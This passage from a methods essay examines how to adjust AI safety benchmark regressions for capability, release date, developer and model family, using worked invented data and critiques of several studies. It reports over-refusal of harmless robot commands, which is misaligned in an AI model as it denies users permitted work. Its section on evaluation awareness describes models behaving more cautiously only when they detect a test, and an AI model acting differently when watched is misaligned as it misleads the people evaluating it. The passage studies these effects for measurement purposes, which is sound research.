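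*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) provides an early version of this contrast, using 12 models and 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairings, the dataset came out before the model's training data ended. Models were significantly more likely to beat a baseline of always guessing the most common label in these pairings than in the other 56. Models fine-tuned for each task did no worse on the newer datasets, so increasing difficulty is not an obvious explanation.

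Li and Flanigan say this kind of analysis has high recall but low precision. It is likely to catch any contamination, but other things can produce the same pattern. Their term "task contamination" also covers training examples of the task, so their result does not separate leaked tests from what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task.

Fairseq MoE, one of the models in the study, came out in December 2021, but its training data ended in February 2019. Sorting benchmarks by its release date would have wrongly treated those published in the almost three years between as possibly part of its training data. A benchmark published after a model's training data ended can still be contaminated. GPT-3 models did notably well on a dataset about central bank statements that appeared after their data ended. Li and Flanigan suggest that the dataset's creators had tested it on these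 models before publishing it, and that OpenAI may have trained on what they sent.

### Withheld and published solutions

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar contrast to much newer models. In this benchmark, models build and change games in Roblox Studio, a game editor, and the results are checked by running the game. Of its 84 core tasks, 46 appeared in October 2025 without reference solutions and 38 in April 2026 with them.

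The two groups of tasks differ in difficulty, so comparing their pass rates directly would be uninformative. Turkel and colleagues instead did the following:

1. For each model, subtract its pass rate on the April tasks from its pass rate on the October tasks.
2. For each of nine pairs of older and newer models, subtract the older model's gap from the newer model's gap.
3. Average these changes within each of four model families, and then across the families.

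The first step removes the effect of a model's overall strength, and the second removes the difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks, leaving any extra improvement on one of the groups. This extra improvement was +0.7 points for Claude, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The average was −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0.

Turkel and colleagues correctly report this as no consistent evidence of contamination, which is weaker than evidence that there was none. With only four families, the test could easily miss an advantage of 4 or 5 points. It also can't detect an advantage that older and newer models gained equally.

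The two groups aren't a clean before-and-after contrast either, because the prompts and automatic checks are public for both. The October tasks had been public for longer, but the April tasks came with solutions, so these advantages could cancel. Timing is probably the bigger weakness. The researchers ran the models between May and July 2026, when the April solutions had been public for about three months at most, and many of the models had probably finished training before the solutions appeared.

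A safety benchmark could provide a much better test if its creators split the items at random, published one half and kept the other private. A random split would make the halves equally difficult on average and equally sensitive to real improvements. The difference between a model's scores on the public and private halves would then directly estimate its safety inflation, which the analyst could subtract from its safety score before computing the residual. The private half would also have to stay hidden from developers during testing, which is difficult when a model runs on its developer's servers.

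### Recognising a test without having seen it

A model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the benchmark. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can come from artificial scenarios, familiar phrasing or the answer format. It may be more common in models released later, because newer training text describes more tests and more capable models may notice more clues.

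Under the rule for residuals, test awareness mainly inflates safety scores. A model that behaves more cautiously only when it notices a test gets a higher safety score but usually not a higher capability score, so its residual rises by the full increase. If awareness grows steadily with capability, it raises the fitted slope instead, which would make scaling look better for safety than it is.

The effect on a date trend depends on how often models in each generation recognise a test and how much their behaviour changes when they do. In the evaluation-prompt experiment in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the chance of passing a typical HarmBench item rose from 50% to 84%. This is a rough upper estimate of the change in behaviour, because some of the rise came from the prompt's request for caution rather than from awareness of the test.

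Suppose, for illustration, that an older model recognises 10% of test items and a newer one 40%, and that recognition has this full effect. The newer model's score would be about 10 points higher even if the two behaved identically with real users. An analyst who had not measured recognition would see this difference as an improvement in safety between generations.

Withheld items don't solve this problem, because private and public items from the same benchmark usually look alike. A model that recognises the style will be equally cautious on both, so a before-and-after comparison will show no difference. Rewording the items may not help either if they still read like test questions.

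A more direct approach is to vary the signs that a prompt is a test. The analyst takes requests from real use, adds typical benchmark features to a random half of them, and runs both halves on models from several generations. If the features raise refusals by 2 points in older models and by 12 in newer ones, then 10 points of the newer models' apparent improvement on the benchmark could come from recognizing that they are being tested. The analyst should run harmless requests in the same way, because the added features could increase refusals of every kind merely by making prompts confusing.

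## Choosing fixed effects and knowing what they absorb

Few developers disclose enough for an analyst to include safety-tuning effort or refusal policy in a regression. Analysts usually give each developer its own intercept instead. These developer fixed effects remove anything that shifts all of a developer's safety scores by the same amount, even if nobody has measured it.

### The within-developer fit

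With developer fixed effects, the regression is:

safety score = developer's intercept + b × capability score + noise

The slope b is the same for every developer. To estimate it, the analyst averages each developer's scores and subtracts those averages from the individual scores. This step, known as demeaning, leaves:

safety score − developer's average safety = b × (capability score − developer's average capability) + remaining noise

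The intercept has gone because it is the same for all of a developer's models.

A single line fitted to the nine invented models had a slope of +2.5, although the true effect of capability was −2. After demeaning, developer A's capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 become −1, 0 and +1, and its safety scores of 48, 46 and 44 become +2, 0 and −2. B's and C's models have the same demeaned values, so the within-developer slope is −2, which matches the true effect. Each developer's intercept is its average safety minus the slope times its average capability, which gives 50 for A, 65 for B and 80 for C. The 15-point differences between successive intercepts are the effect of one unit of effort.

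Differences between developers caused the wrong sign in the single-line fit. A line through the three developers' averages has a slope of +3. The single line mixes this with the within-developer slope, weighting each by its share of the variation in capability. Only 10% of that variation lies within developers, so:

0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 3 = +2.5

The within-developer share of the variation is worth calculating before choosing fixed effects for real data, because developer fixed effects leave only that variation to work with.

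In real data, a developer's intercept also absorbs the effects of its refusal policy, its in-house training data, any filters on its service and any test leak that affected all its models equally. It also absorbs any error in the capability score that is the same for all the developer's models. If a mathematics-heavy score understates every Claude model's capability by one unit, the slope doesn't change, but Anthropic's intercept shifts by the value of the slope.

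Comparing intercepts also requires extrapolation. A's most capable model scores 3 and C's least capable scores 7, so their capability ranges don't overlap. The 30-point gap between their intercepts is right only if both lines stay straight and parallel from 3 to 7.

### When effort rises with each release

Fixed effects can't remove an influence that changes from one of a developer's models to the next. Suppose that every developer adds 0.2 units of safety-tuning effort with each release. A's three models now get 0, 0.2 and 0.4 units and score 48, 49 and 50. The omitted-variable formula applies within developers just as it does across them:

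within-developer slope = −2 + 15 × 0.2 = +1

An analyst would conclude that capability improves safety, and would be wrong despite having controlled for the developer.

The intercepts are wrong too. They fall to 47, 53 and 59, so C's advantage over A appears to be 12 points instead of 30. The regression attributes the other 18 points to capability, because its slope is 3 points per unit too high and C's models are on average 6 units more capable than A's.

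Adding release date to the regression doesn't solve the problem here, because each developer's capability rises by one unit per release. After subtracting each developer's mean, date and capability are the same three numbers: −1, 0 and +1. The data fit equally well if capability lowers safety by 2 points per unit and each release adds 3, or if capability raises safety by 4 points per unit and each release subtracts 3. Separate intercepts for each release period don't help either if all three developers release on the same schedule, because the developer and period intercepts together then predict every capability score exactly.

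Real release histories are less regular, so the software will usually return an estimate. That estimate depends on the few models that depart from their developer's trend, such as a small model released after a large one. If date and capability have a correlation of 0.9 within developers, including both in the regression makes the standard error of the capability slope about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Developers that release several sizes at once are more informative, provided they give every size the same safety training.

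### Noise in the capability score

Demeaning also makes measurement error more harmful, because subtracting developer averages removes most of the true differences between models but hardly any of the noise. Suppose the measured capability score equals the true score plus random noise with a variance of 1. The true scores of the nine models have a variance of 7.5, so the score's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true differences, is 7.5 / 8.5 = 0.88. Within each developer, the true variance is only 1, so the reliability falls to 1 / 2 = 0.50.

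Noise of this kind pulls a slope towards zero, roughly in proportion to reliability:

expected slope ≈ true slope × reliability

The within-developer slope shrinks from −2 to about −1, while the single-line slope shrinks only from 2.5 to about 2.2. The table shows how each problem alone affects the fixed-effects results. The correct gap between C and A is 30 points in every row.

| Situation | Within-developer slope | Intercepts of A, B and C | C minus A |
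|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, no noise | −2 | 50, 65, 80 | 30 |
| Effort rises by 0.2 per release | +1 | 47, 53, 59 | 12 |
| Noise of variance 1 in capability | about −1 | about 48, 60, 72 | about 24 |

A slope near zero after demeaning is therefore ambiguous. In *XL-SafetyBench*, for example, the link between MMLU scores and successful attacks almost vanished after a similar adjustment. Ability may have little effect on safety there, or the remaining differences in MMLU scores may be mostly noise.

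A good capability score is probably less noisy than the one in this example. In the analysis by Ren and colleagues, the first principal component of twelve standardised benchmarks explained 70.8% of their variance, so its own variance is about 8.5. The other eleven components average about 0.32. If the noise variance is also about 0.32, reliability is about 0.96 across all models. If a tenth of the true variation lies within developers, as in the invented data, reliability within developers would be about 0.72. A slope estimated within developers would then shrink by over a quarter, which is still too much to ignore.

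An analyst can estimate the within-developer reliability by randomly splitting the capability benchmarks into two halves, computing each model's score on both, subtracting developer averages, and correlating the results. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full score is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of one third implies a reliability of 0.50. Dividing the slope by the reliability corrects the shrinkage but enlarges the standard error by the same factor. The correction is too small if both halves share an error, for example because one model's answers were badly formatted throughout.

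### What each kind of fixed effect absorbs

Analysts can also give intercepts to other groups. Narrower groups absorb more omitted factors but leave less variation in capability.

| Separate intercept for each | Absorbs | Leaves | Can no longer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Average effort, usual refusal policy, in-house data | Changes between releases and between model families | Effects of company-wide traits, such as a transparency grade |
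| Model family | The family's shared design, data and training recipe | Differences between sizes, including extra tuning for the flagship | Progress from one family to the next |
| Release period | Industry-wide changes in methods, data and average exposure to the test | Differences between developers in the same period | Whether the industry's models are getting safer |
| Developer in each period | Everything a developer did alike for the models it released in that period | Differences between models released together | Changes in a developer's safety work over time |
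| Model | Everything constant about a model, including capability, developer and date | Differences between test conditions | The effect of capability, and any ranking of models |

Developer-by-period effects would solve the problem of rising effort, but only if developers release at least two models in the same period. In the invented data, each developer releases only one model per period, so demeaning would turn every score into zero and leave no variation to analyze.

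Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used developer and period intercepts together on a large scale. They studied a capability benchmark, MMLU-Pro, with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds of MMLU-Pro score = constant + b × log compute + period effect + developer effect + residual

The log-odds of a score are log(score / (1 − score)). A tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Mertens and colleagues convert each developer's effect into the extra compute that would have the same effect. Compared with small developers, Microsoft's intercept is equivalent to using 60 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's to using 2.3 times as much.

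Mertens and colleagues interpret the developer effects as proprietary technology, which could include better data, fine-tuning or larger models used as teachers. But training on the test task would also raise a developer's effect. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are also imprecise, being only slightly larger than their standard errors.

The residuals show more about the limits of fixed effects. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues still find that, among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons, along with innovations that a fixed company effect can't capture because they arrive partway through the period. They had too few models to let company effects change over time. They measure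 capability rather than safety, but if models from one developer differ this much in efficiency, it would be optimistic to assume that they all get the same safety training.

### Developer, family and model effects in Lumen-bench

A safety benchmark shows how much the choice between developer and model-family fixed effects can matter. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models from nine providers, given access to software tools, would carry out harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out job candidates with disabilities. Another model judged whether each action was harmful.

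Eight of the models are Alibaba's, from two generations:

| Qwen3 model | Harmful actions | Qwen3.5 model | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.3% | 9B | 2.5% |
| 14B | 46.0% | 27B | 0.3% |
| 32B | 33.4% | 35B | 0.9% |
| 235B | 15.3% | 397B | 0.3% |

About 80% of the variation among these eight models is between the two generations. Before any adjustment for capability, a single Alibaba intercept would be 18% harmful actions, which describes neither generation. If the newer models were also more capable, the within-developer slope for capability would include much of the improvement, even though it may have come from changes to Alibaba's safety training or data. Family intercepts remove the difference between generations, including the work that made Qwen3.5 safer, so they are better suited to studying how safety changes with scale than to deciding who deserves credit for it.

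For their main regression, Bonás and colleagues went further and gave each model its own intercept. This works because every model faced the same 6,480 cases, which combined 108 scenarios, five languages, two system prompts, and either no social pressure or one of five kinds. One system prompt told the model to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, and the neutral prompt omitted this instruction. A model's capability and release date are the same under both prompts, so neither can explain a difference in its responses between them.

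The odds of a harmful action were 11.5 times as high under the neutral prompt, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 20.1. This is good evidence that instructions matter, and it requires no assumption about who trained the models or how. The regression can't show whether more capable models behave more safely, because the model intercepts absorb capability completely. It could still test, with an interaction term, whether the prompt matters more for more capable models. But that test would again compare different models, so developer or release date could confound it.

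Model intercepts absorb only influences that act equally in every condition. Under the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in 1.2% of English cases and 40.2% of Hindi cases, so no single intercept can describe it in both languages. Bonás and colleagues therefore base their claims about language on paired tests, where each model contributes one difference between English and another language. Under the ethical prompt, 14 models did worse in Hindi than in English, 4 did better and 12 tied.

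The logistic regression also had to leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 because they took no harmful actions. The best-fitting intercept for such a model is minus infinity, a problem called separation. The odds ratio of 11.5 therefore describes only the 27 models that took at least one harmful action.

The three models that show no change can stay in the analysis if the change is measured in percentage points. Harmful actions rose from 2.8% to 13.6% across all 30 models, an increase of 10.9 points. Without the three, the increase would be about 12.1 points. Developer intercepts would instead remove Anthropic from the regression, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is its only model in the sample. OpenAI and Google would remain through their other models.

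Adding fixed effects to a logistic regression can also change the coefficient even without confounding. The overall rates of 2.8% and 13.6% imply an odds ratio of only about 5.6, half the figure from the regression. Confounding by model can't explain this gap, because every model faced both prompts equally often. The gap arises because odds ratios don't average like ordinary differences. Suppose one model's rate of harmful actions rises from 1% to 10% and another's rises from 50% to 92%. The odds rise about elevenfold for each model, but the average rate rises from 25.5% to 51%, which is only a threefold rise in the odds. An analyst who sees the coefficient change after adding fixed effects therefore shouldn't attribute the whole change to confounding.

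### Random intercepts and Mundlak's device

Random intercepts are a popular compromise. The regression still gives each developer its own intercept, but treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. The analyst can then keep developers that have only one model and include company-wide traits that fixed effects would absorb.

It also makes the estimates more stable for developers with few models. Suppose the intercepts have a variance of 225, as they do for A, B and C, and the safety scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the slope is known, the method moves a developer's intercept 31% of the way towards the average if the developer has one model, but only 5% if it has eight. This makes a developer less likely to rank first or last in a league table because of one lucky or unlucky result.

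The price is an assumption that the intercepts are unrelated to capability. The nine models break it badly, since developers with more capable models also do more tuning. Random intercepts use some of the differences between developers to estimate the slope, with this weight relative to differences within developers:

weight = noise variance / (noise variance + models per developer × intercept variance)

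Even if the analyst knew both variances, noise in the safety benchmark would partly determine how far the estimate moves towards the misleading pattern between developers. With noise of 10 points in the safety scores, the weight would be 0.13 and the slope about +0.7. With noise of 5 points, the weight would be 0.04 and the slope −0.8. The true slope is −2 in both cases.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses random intercepts to capture differences between model families. Its data contain 285 models from 170 families, counting a base model and its fine-tuned version as different families, so at least 55 families must have only one model. With family fixed effects, these single-model families would contribute nothing to the slope estimates.

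For each of four skills, Cai and colleagues write a model's ability as the sum of its family's ability and the effects of model size and the amount of training data. They assume that family ability follows a normal distribution centred on zero, whatever the family's typical model size or amount of training data. This assumption would fail if developers that train on more data also have better training recipes, and the estimated effect of data would then include some of the benefit of the recipes. Nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals they show contain the models' actual scores, but accurate prediction doesn't rule out confounding.

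Yair Mundlak's remedy, from 1978, is to add each developer's average capability as a second predictor:

safety score = a + b × capability score + k × developer's average capability + random intercept + noise

The coefficient k picks up the tendency of intercepts to rise or fall with average capability, so b no longer has to. For the nine models, the result is:

safety score = 40 − 2 × capability score + 5 × developer's average capability

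This fits every model exactly and recovers the correct slope. The 5 is the slope across developer averages (+3) minus the slope within developers (−2). If k is close to zero, ordinary random intercepts may be safe, but with few developers the estimate of k will usually be too imprecise to tell.

In a linear regression, adding the group averages of the predictors gives the same slope as fixed effects. *Fixed Effects and the Generalized Mundlak Estimator* (2018) describes this equivalence, but also cautions that simple additive intercepts may not capture every relevant difference between groups. According to *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2023), the linear regression slope remains reliable in large samples even if the intercepts don't vary linearly with the averages. The slope is less reliable in this situation when using logistic regression, which is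 common for pass-or-fail safety tests. *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (2024) finds that the size of the bias in that case depends on how the intercepts vary with the predictors.

Mundlak's device also allows company-wide predictors, such as whether a developer releases its weights. *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* cautions that the coefficients of these predictors may be unreliable if the predictors are related to the remaining random intercepts. That seems likely for open weights, since developers that release them may also differ from other developers in refusal policy and budget.

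With this device, ranking developers by their random intercepts can give the wrong answer to the credit question. In the invented data, those intercepts are all zero because average capability already predicts each developer's tuning perfectly, so the ranking would suggest that A, B and C do equally good safety work. To recover the 50, 65 and 80 from the fixed-effects fit, the analyst has to add back the constant of 40 and k times average capability (10 for A, 25 for B and 40 for C). The slope is the same as with fixed effects, so rising effort and noisy capability scores distort it in the same way.

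### Families may differ in slope as well as intercept

All the regressions so far give every developer the same slope. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, offer a useful way to think about when this is reasonable. They divide the path from computing power to a benchmark result into two steps:

capability = family's intercept + family's slope × log compute

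benchmark result = function of capability, the same for all families

In this account, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 pretrained models from 21 families, using a few principal components as capability scores. Within each family with compute figures, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, with R² above 0.9. This fit is less impressive than it sounds because many families have only three to five models, and a straight line easily fits so few rising points.

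If safety benchmarks followed the second equation, two models with the same capabilities would have the same expected safety score whoever made them. Developer intercepts would all be equal and residual safety scores would be pure noise, so including developer intercepts in a safety regression in effect tests whether the equation holds for safety. The large AgentHarm gap between Nova-Pro and Mistral-Large makes it hard to believe that it does, although GPQA alone is a poor measure of capability as Ruan and colleagues define it.

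Using training compute in place of a capability score changes what the slopes and intercepts measure. Suppose each unit of capability lowers safety by 2 points in every family. If ten times more compute adds 1 unit of capability in one family and 2 in another, regressing safety on log compute (base 10) would give slopes of −2 and −4, even though capability has the same effect in both. The intercepts would also reflect how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. A family that gets 1.5 more units of capability than another from the same compute would appear 3 points less safe at that level of compute.

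Estimating a separate slope for each family takes more data than most families provide. With two models, the line passes through both points, so no data remain to check the fit. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sloth* that such estimates are hard or impossible with few models per family. Their method gives each family its own intercept but assumes that size and training data affect a given skill equally in all families. One model is then enough to estimate a new family's intercept, and the method predicted the scores of larger models about as well as its rivals or better.

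The intercept in *Sloth* "will absorb all hidden factors specific to family i", including data quality and post-training. A base model and its instruction-tuned version count as separate families, so the difference between their intercepts can show the average effect of post-training on each skill. But if post-training helps large models more than small ones, a slope shared across families can't represent that difference. Cai and colleagues also use a shared slope and leave family-specific slopes to future work, noting that gains from scale may differ, for example, between base and post-trained models.

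Slopes do seem to differ. Among the 122 models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues find that ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct MMLU-Pro answer by 1.10 for models below the median compute and by 0.47 for those above it. The gaps between developers change too. Microsoft's intercept exceeds Google's by about 1.4 in the lower half and by only 0.04 in the upper half. These figures are imprecise because each half has just 61 models, but a single intercept per developer would have hidden the change.

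The same applies to safety in *Lumen-bench*. From Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-235B, the rate of harmful actions falls by 31 percentage points. All four Qwen3.5 models have rates below 3%, so that family has almost no room to improve with size. A shared slope would be too shallow for Qwen3 and too steep for Qwen3.5. Part of this difference comes from the test's lower limit rather than from training, so a harder benchmark might show similar slopes.

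When two developers' slopes differ, the gap between them depends on the capability level at which the analyst measures it. In the invented data, suppose C's safety fell by only 1 point per unit of capability, with the same average of 64. C's line would be 24 points above A's at a capability of 2, where A's models are, and 30 points above it at 8, where C's are. The difference in intercepts, measured at a capability of zero, would be 22. An analyst who suspects unequal slopes should report the gap at a capability level that both developers' models reach. If there is no such level, as with A and C, comparing the developers at equal capability requires an assumption about the slopes.

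## Reading published analyses that adjust for family and date

Three studies from 2026 adjust for both release date and a model's family or developer, and their results for date differ. Newer models refused harmful commands to a hospital robot more often than older models, but they were no closer to human moral preferences and gave no higher estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The studies use parameter counts or prices instead of a capability score, which changes what their date coefficients mean.

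### Harmful commands to a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested whether language models would obey harmful commands if they controlled a robot that helps hospital patients. Each prompt gave the model a description of a simulated patient room and one of 270 harmful commands, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. The model could refuse or return a plan made up of robot skills. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. A model's violation rate is the share of its responses judged to break at least one.

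The 72 models came out between January 2024 and April 2026, and their violation rates range from 6.3% to 98.1%. Release date has a Spearman correlation of −0.612 with the violation rate, so newer models tend to be safer. The correlation is weaker among the 26 proprietary models (−0.403) and among the 46 open-weight models (−0.463). The overall correlation is probably stronger because the proprietary models are newer and safer on average.

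To separate date from size, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 of the open-weight models:

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size − 0.130 × date + family's random intercept + noise

Size is the logarithm of the parameter count. The study calls the two effects standardised, but it standardised only the predictors, so the effects are in units of the violation rate. A model one standard deviation newer than another of the same size has a violation rate 13.0 points lower (95% interval 8.5 to 17.6).

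Before this adjustment, Llama models averaged 80.7% and Qwen models 63.4%. But in the regression, the estimated variance of the family intercepts was below 0.001, compared with 0.022 for the remaining noise. Nakao and Takemoto say this suggests that size and recency explain most of the differences between families, but they warn that four families are too few for a conclusive result.

### What a family variance of zero shows

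When the estimated variance is zero, every family gets the same intercept. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) points out that the regression is then equivalent to one that leaves the groups out. The published figures are consistent with this, since every coefficient has 42 degrees of freedom (45 models minus 3 coefficients), as in an ordinary regression. The family term therefore did not change the estimated effects of size and date, even though the study describes them as controlling for family.

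An estimated family variance of zero is also weak evidence that the families are alike. With four families of equal size and as much noise as in this study, the estimate would be zero about 60% of the time if the families were identical, about 27% of the time if their true intercepts had a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 8% of the time if the standard deviation were 10 points. The result counts against very large family effects, but gaps of 5 or 6 points could easily have gone undetected.

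There are about 11 models in each family, but too few families. Nakao and Takemoto also ran a regression on all 12,150 individual responses and again found a family variance of zero, but those responses come from the same four families. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) describes variance estimates of zero as a known problem when there are very few groups, and suggests using Bayesian priors to stabilise them.

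Family and date also overlap. The Llama models in the study all derive from versions 3, 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models include much later generations. Suppose family L has one model each from years 1 and 2, both with violation rates of 80%, and family Q has one each from years 3 and 4, both with rates of 60%. Neither family improved, but a single line fitted to the four models falls by 8 percentage points a year. The families' average residuals from that line differ by only 4 points, although their violation rates differ by 20. With realistic noise, a regression could easily assign zero variance to family and a large effect to date.

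*Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) is more reassuring about small numbers of groups. In simulations with three, five or ten groups, the estimates of group variance were too low, but the slopes showed no noticeable bias. However, Gomes generated the predictors independently of the groups, so they could not be systematically correlated with differences between groups, as release date can be when some model families are older than others.

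Oberpriller and colleagues recommend switching to fixed effects after a singular fit, in which an estimated variance is zero or a correlation between random effects is close to −1 or 1. For the robot study, switching would add only three coefficients and would show whether newer models are safer than older ones from the same family.

The date effect might shrink, since Nakao and Takemoto report that the trend is weaker or inconsistent in families such as Qwen, which probably supplies much of the date variation within open-weight families. They also note that Llama models kept high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters, and suggest training data and alignment methods as the reason. That is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion that size and recency explain most of the differences between families.

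*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them. On ToxiGen, a test involving toxic text about demographic groups, the rate of unsafe responses stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama family has the highest violation rates in the robot study, so a family effect on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

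A "family" in the robot study can also include models from more than one developer. Fourteen of the open-weight models are medical versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, mostly made by other organisations, and the originals are in the sample too. A family intercept can't adjust for the effects of the medical training. The 45 models are also less independent than the standard error calculation assumes.

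### The gap between proprietary and open-weight models

The median violation rate is 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Nakao and Takemoto fitted violation rate against release date separately for each group and found largely parallel lines, with the proprietary line consistently lower. Release date therefore doesn't account for the gap, which shows little sign of narrowing.

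Model size might account for some of the 49-point difference in medians between proprietary and open-weight models, but developers of proprietary models don't disclose parameter counts. At 10.5 points per standard deviation of size, proprietary models would have to be 4.7 standard deviations larger to explain the whole difference. Safety tuning and service filters probably contribute, as they may to the similar gap on HarmBench. The regression excluded proprietary models, so its near-zero family variance is not evidence that Claude, GPT and Gemini would score similarly after adjustment.

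Google's proprietary Gemini models average 28.0% and its open-weight Gemma models average 64.4%. The gap could come from differences in size or release date as well as in safety training.

A greater tendency to refuse commands, even harmless ones, may explain part of the trend within some families. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful command as a harmless one and counted how often models refused the harmless version. Across all 72 models, this over-refusal rate is almost uncorrelated with the violation rate (−0.099), but the correlation is −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest Claude models in the sample, refused 33.5% of the harmless commands.

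### Agreement with human moral preferences

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) examines whether larger models make moral choices more like those of people. The human data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations and measured how much each of nine factors, such as a person's age, changed each configuration's choices. The outcome is the distance between a configuration's nine numbers and the human averages. A smaller distance means closer agreement with the participants, who were mostly from Western countries, but not necessarily safer behaviour.

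The full regression is:

log distance = a + b × log size + c × date + e × reasoning + f × log size × reasoning + family's intercept + family's slope × log size + noise

Reasoning is 1 for configurations that work through a problem at length before answering and 0 for the rest. Across all 75 configurations, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to the human averages. Takemoto then started from a regression with size alone and added one term at a time:

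| Term added | Chi-squared | p | Date coefficient after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.010 |
| Reasoning | 7.24 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Size × reasoning | 5.05 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

Each date coefficient has a standard error of 0.023. When the regression contains only size and date, the 95% interval for the yearly change in distance runs from an 8% fall to a 14% rise. The data are therefore consistent with a modest improvement over time. Of the models, 95% came out in 2024 and 2025.

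The date coefficient falls from 0.034 to 0.010 when reasoning is added to the regression. Reasoning configurations are newer and agree better with people, so a regression that omits reasoning attributes some of that agreement to date. By the omitted-variable formula, this drop implies that the share of reasoning configurations rose by about 0.32 per year at a given size (0.024 divided by reasoning's coefficient of 0.074). Reasoning is a confounder for the effect of size, but if the question is whether newer models are better, reasoning is one of the ways they improved.

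The family adjustment is coarse. Takemoto uses five groups: DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other". "Other" includes GPT, Claude and Mistral models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral share an intercept and a slope. Differences between these developers can still influence the estimated effects of size and date. Errors in size could also matter, because the parameter counts for proprietary models are estimates from published literature.

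Five groups are also too few for the random effects in this regression. The estimated correlation between the families' intercepts and slopes is exactly −1.00, so this is another singular fit. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the families' lines all cross at around 13 billion parameters, where every family would agree equally well with people. There is no obvious reason to expect this. The effect of size is more convincing than this fit suggests, because distance also falls with size when Takemoto fits each of the five groups separately.

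As a further check on date, Takemoto adjusted distance for size and correlated the residuals with release date, which gave a Spearman correlation of 0.047 (p = 0.69). Takemoto did not adjust date for size as well, which biases the result towards zero, though probably by too little to matter. In a linear version of the check, the correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between size and date, so even if r were 0.9, the corrected figure would be only about 0.11. The regression containing both size and date is better evidence.

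### Estimates of existential risk

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, a question taken from a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

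This outcome is a stated opinion, and neither a high nor a low answer is safer. Kauk cautions that model outputs are not beliefs and that the answers probably echo training data, including published surveys. The study is still useful here because it has many more developers than the other two, and its regression has a similar form:

log-odds of the stated probability = region + date + log price + log context length + open weights + reasoning setting + developer's random intercept + model's random intercept

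Each additional year multiplies the odds by 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.22. A model that would otherwise answer 10% would answer between 9.3% and 11.9% a year later, so large yearly changes are unlikely. Price has a clearer effect. A tenfold higher price multiplies the odds by 1.29, and the fitted estimate rises from 7.0% for a very cheap model to 13.2% for an expensive one.

With 33 developers, the regression has a much better chance of estimating how much developers differ. But the random intercepts still require that these differences be unrelated to price and date. If developers of expensive models also train them on more text about AI risk, part of the estimated price effect comes from differences between developers. Kauk already uses a version of Mundlak's device for the reasoning setting, and anyone could use the public data to do the same for price and date by adding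 each developer's average price and average date to the regression.

Release date here means the date a model first appeared on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. This may be later than the model's original release. The sample contains only models that were still listed in November 2026, and half of them had first appeared since 5 March that year. If OpenRouter drops older models selectively, the older models that remain may not represent their generation.

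A reviewer who looks only at the date coefficient for the central estimate can also miss changes in the spread of the answers and in the models' own uncertainty ranges. The standard deviation of the answers fell from 5.5 points among models listed before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. The upper ends of the uncertainty ranges rose with date, although the central estimates did not.

### Why date matters in one study and not the others

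| | Robot commands | Moral preferences | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the regression | 45 | 75 configurations | 241 |
| Groups | 4 families | 5 families, including "Other" | 33 developers |
| Stand-in for capability | Parameter count | Parameter count | Price |
| Date effect | Violation rate falls 13.0 points per standard deviation | Distance rises 2% per year (interval −8% to +14%) | Odds rise 6% per year (interval −8% to +22%) |

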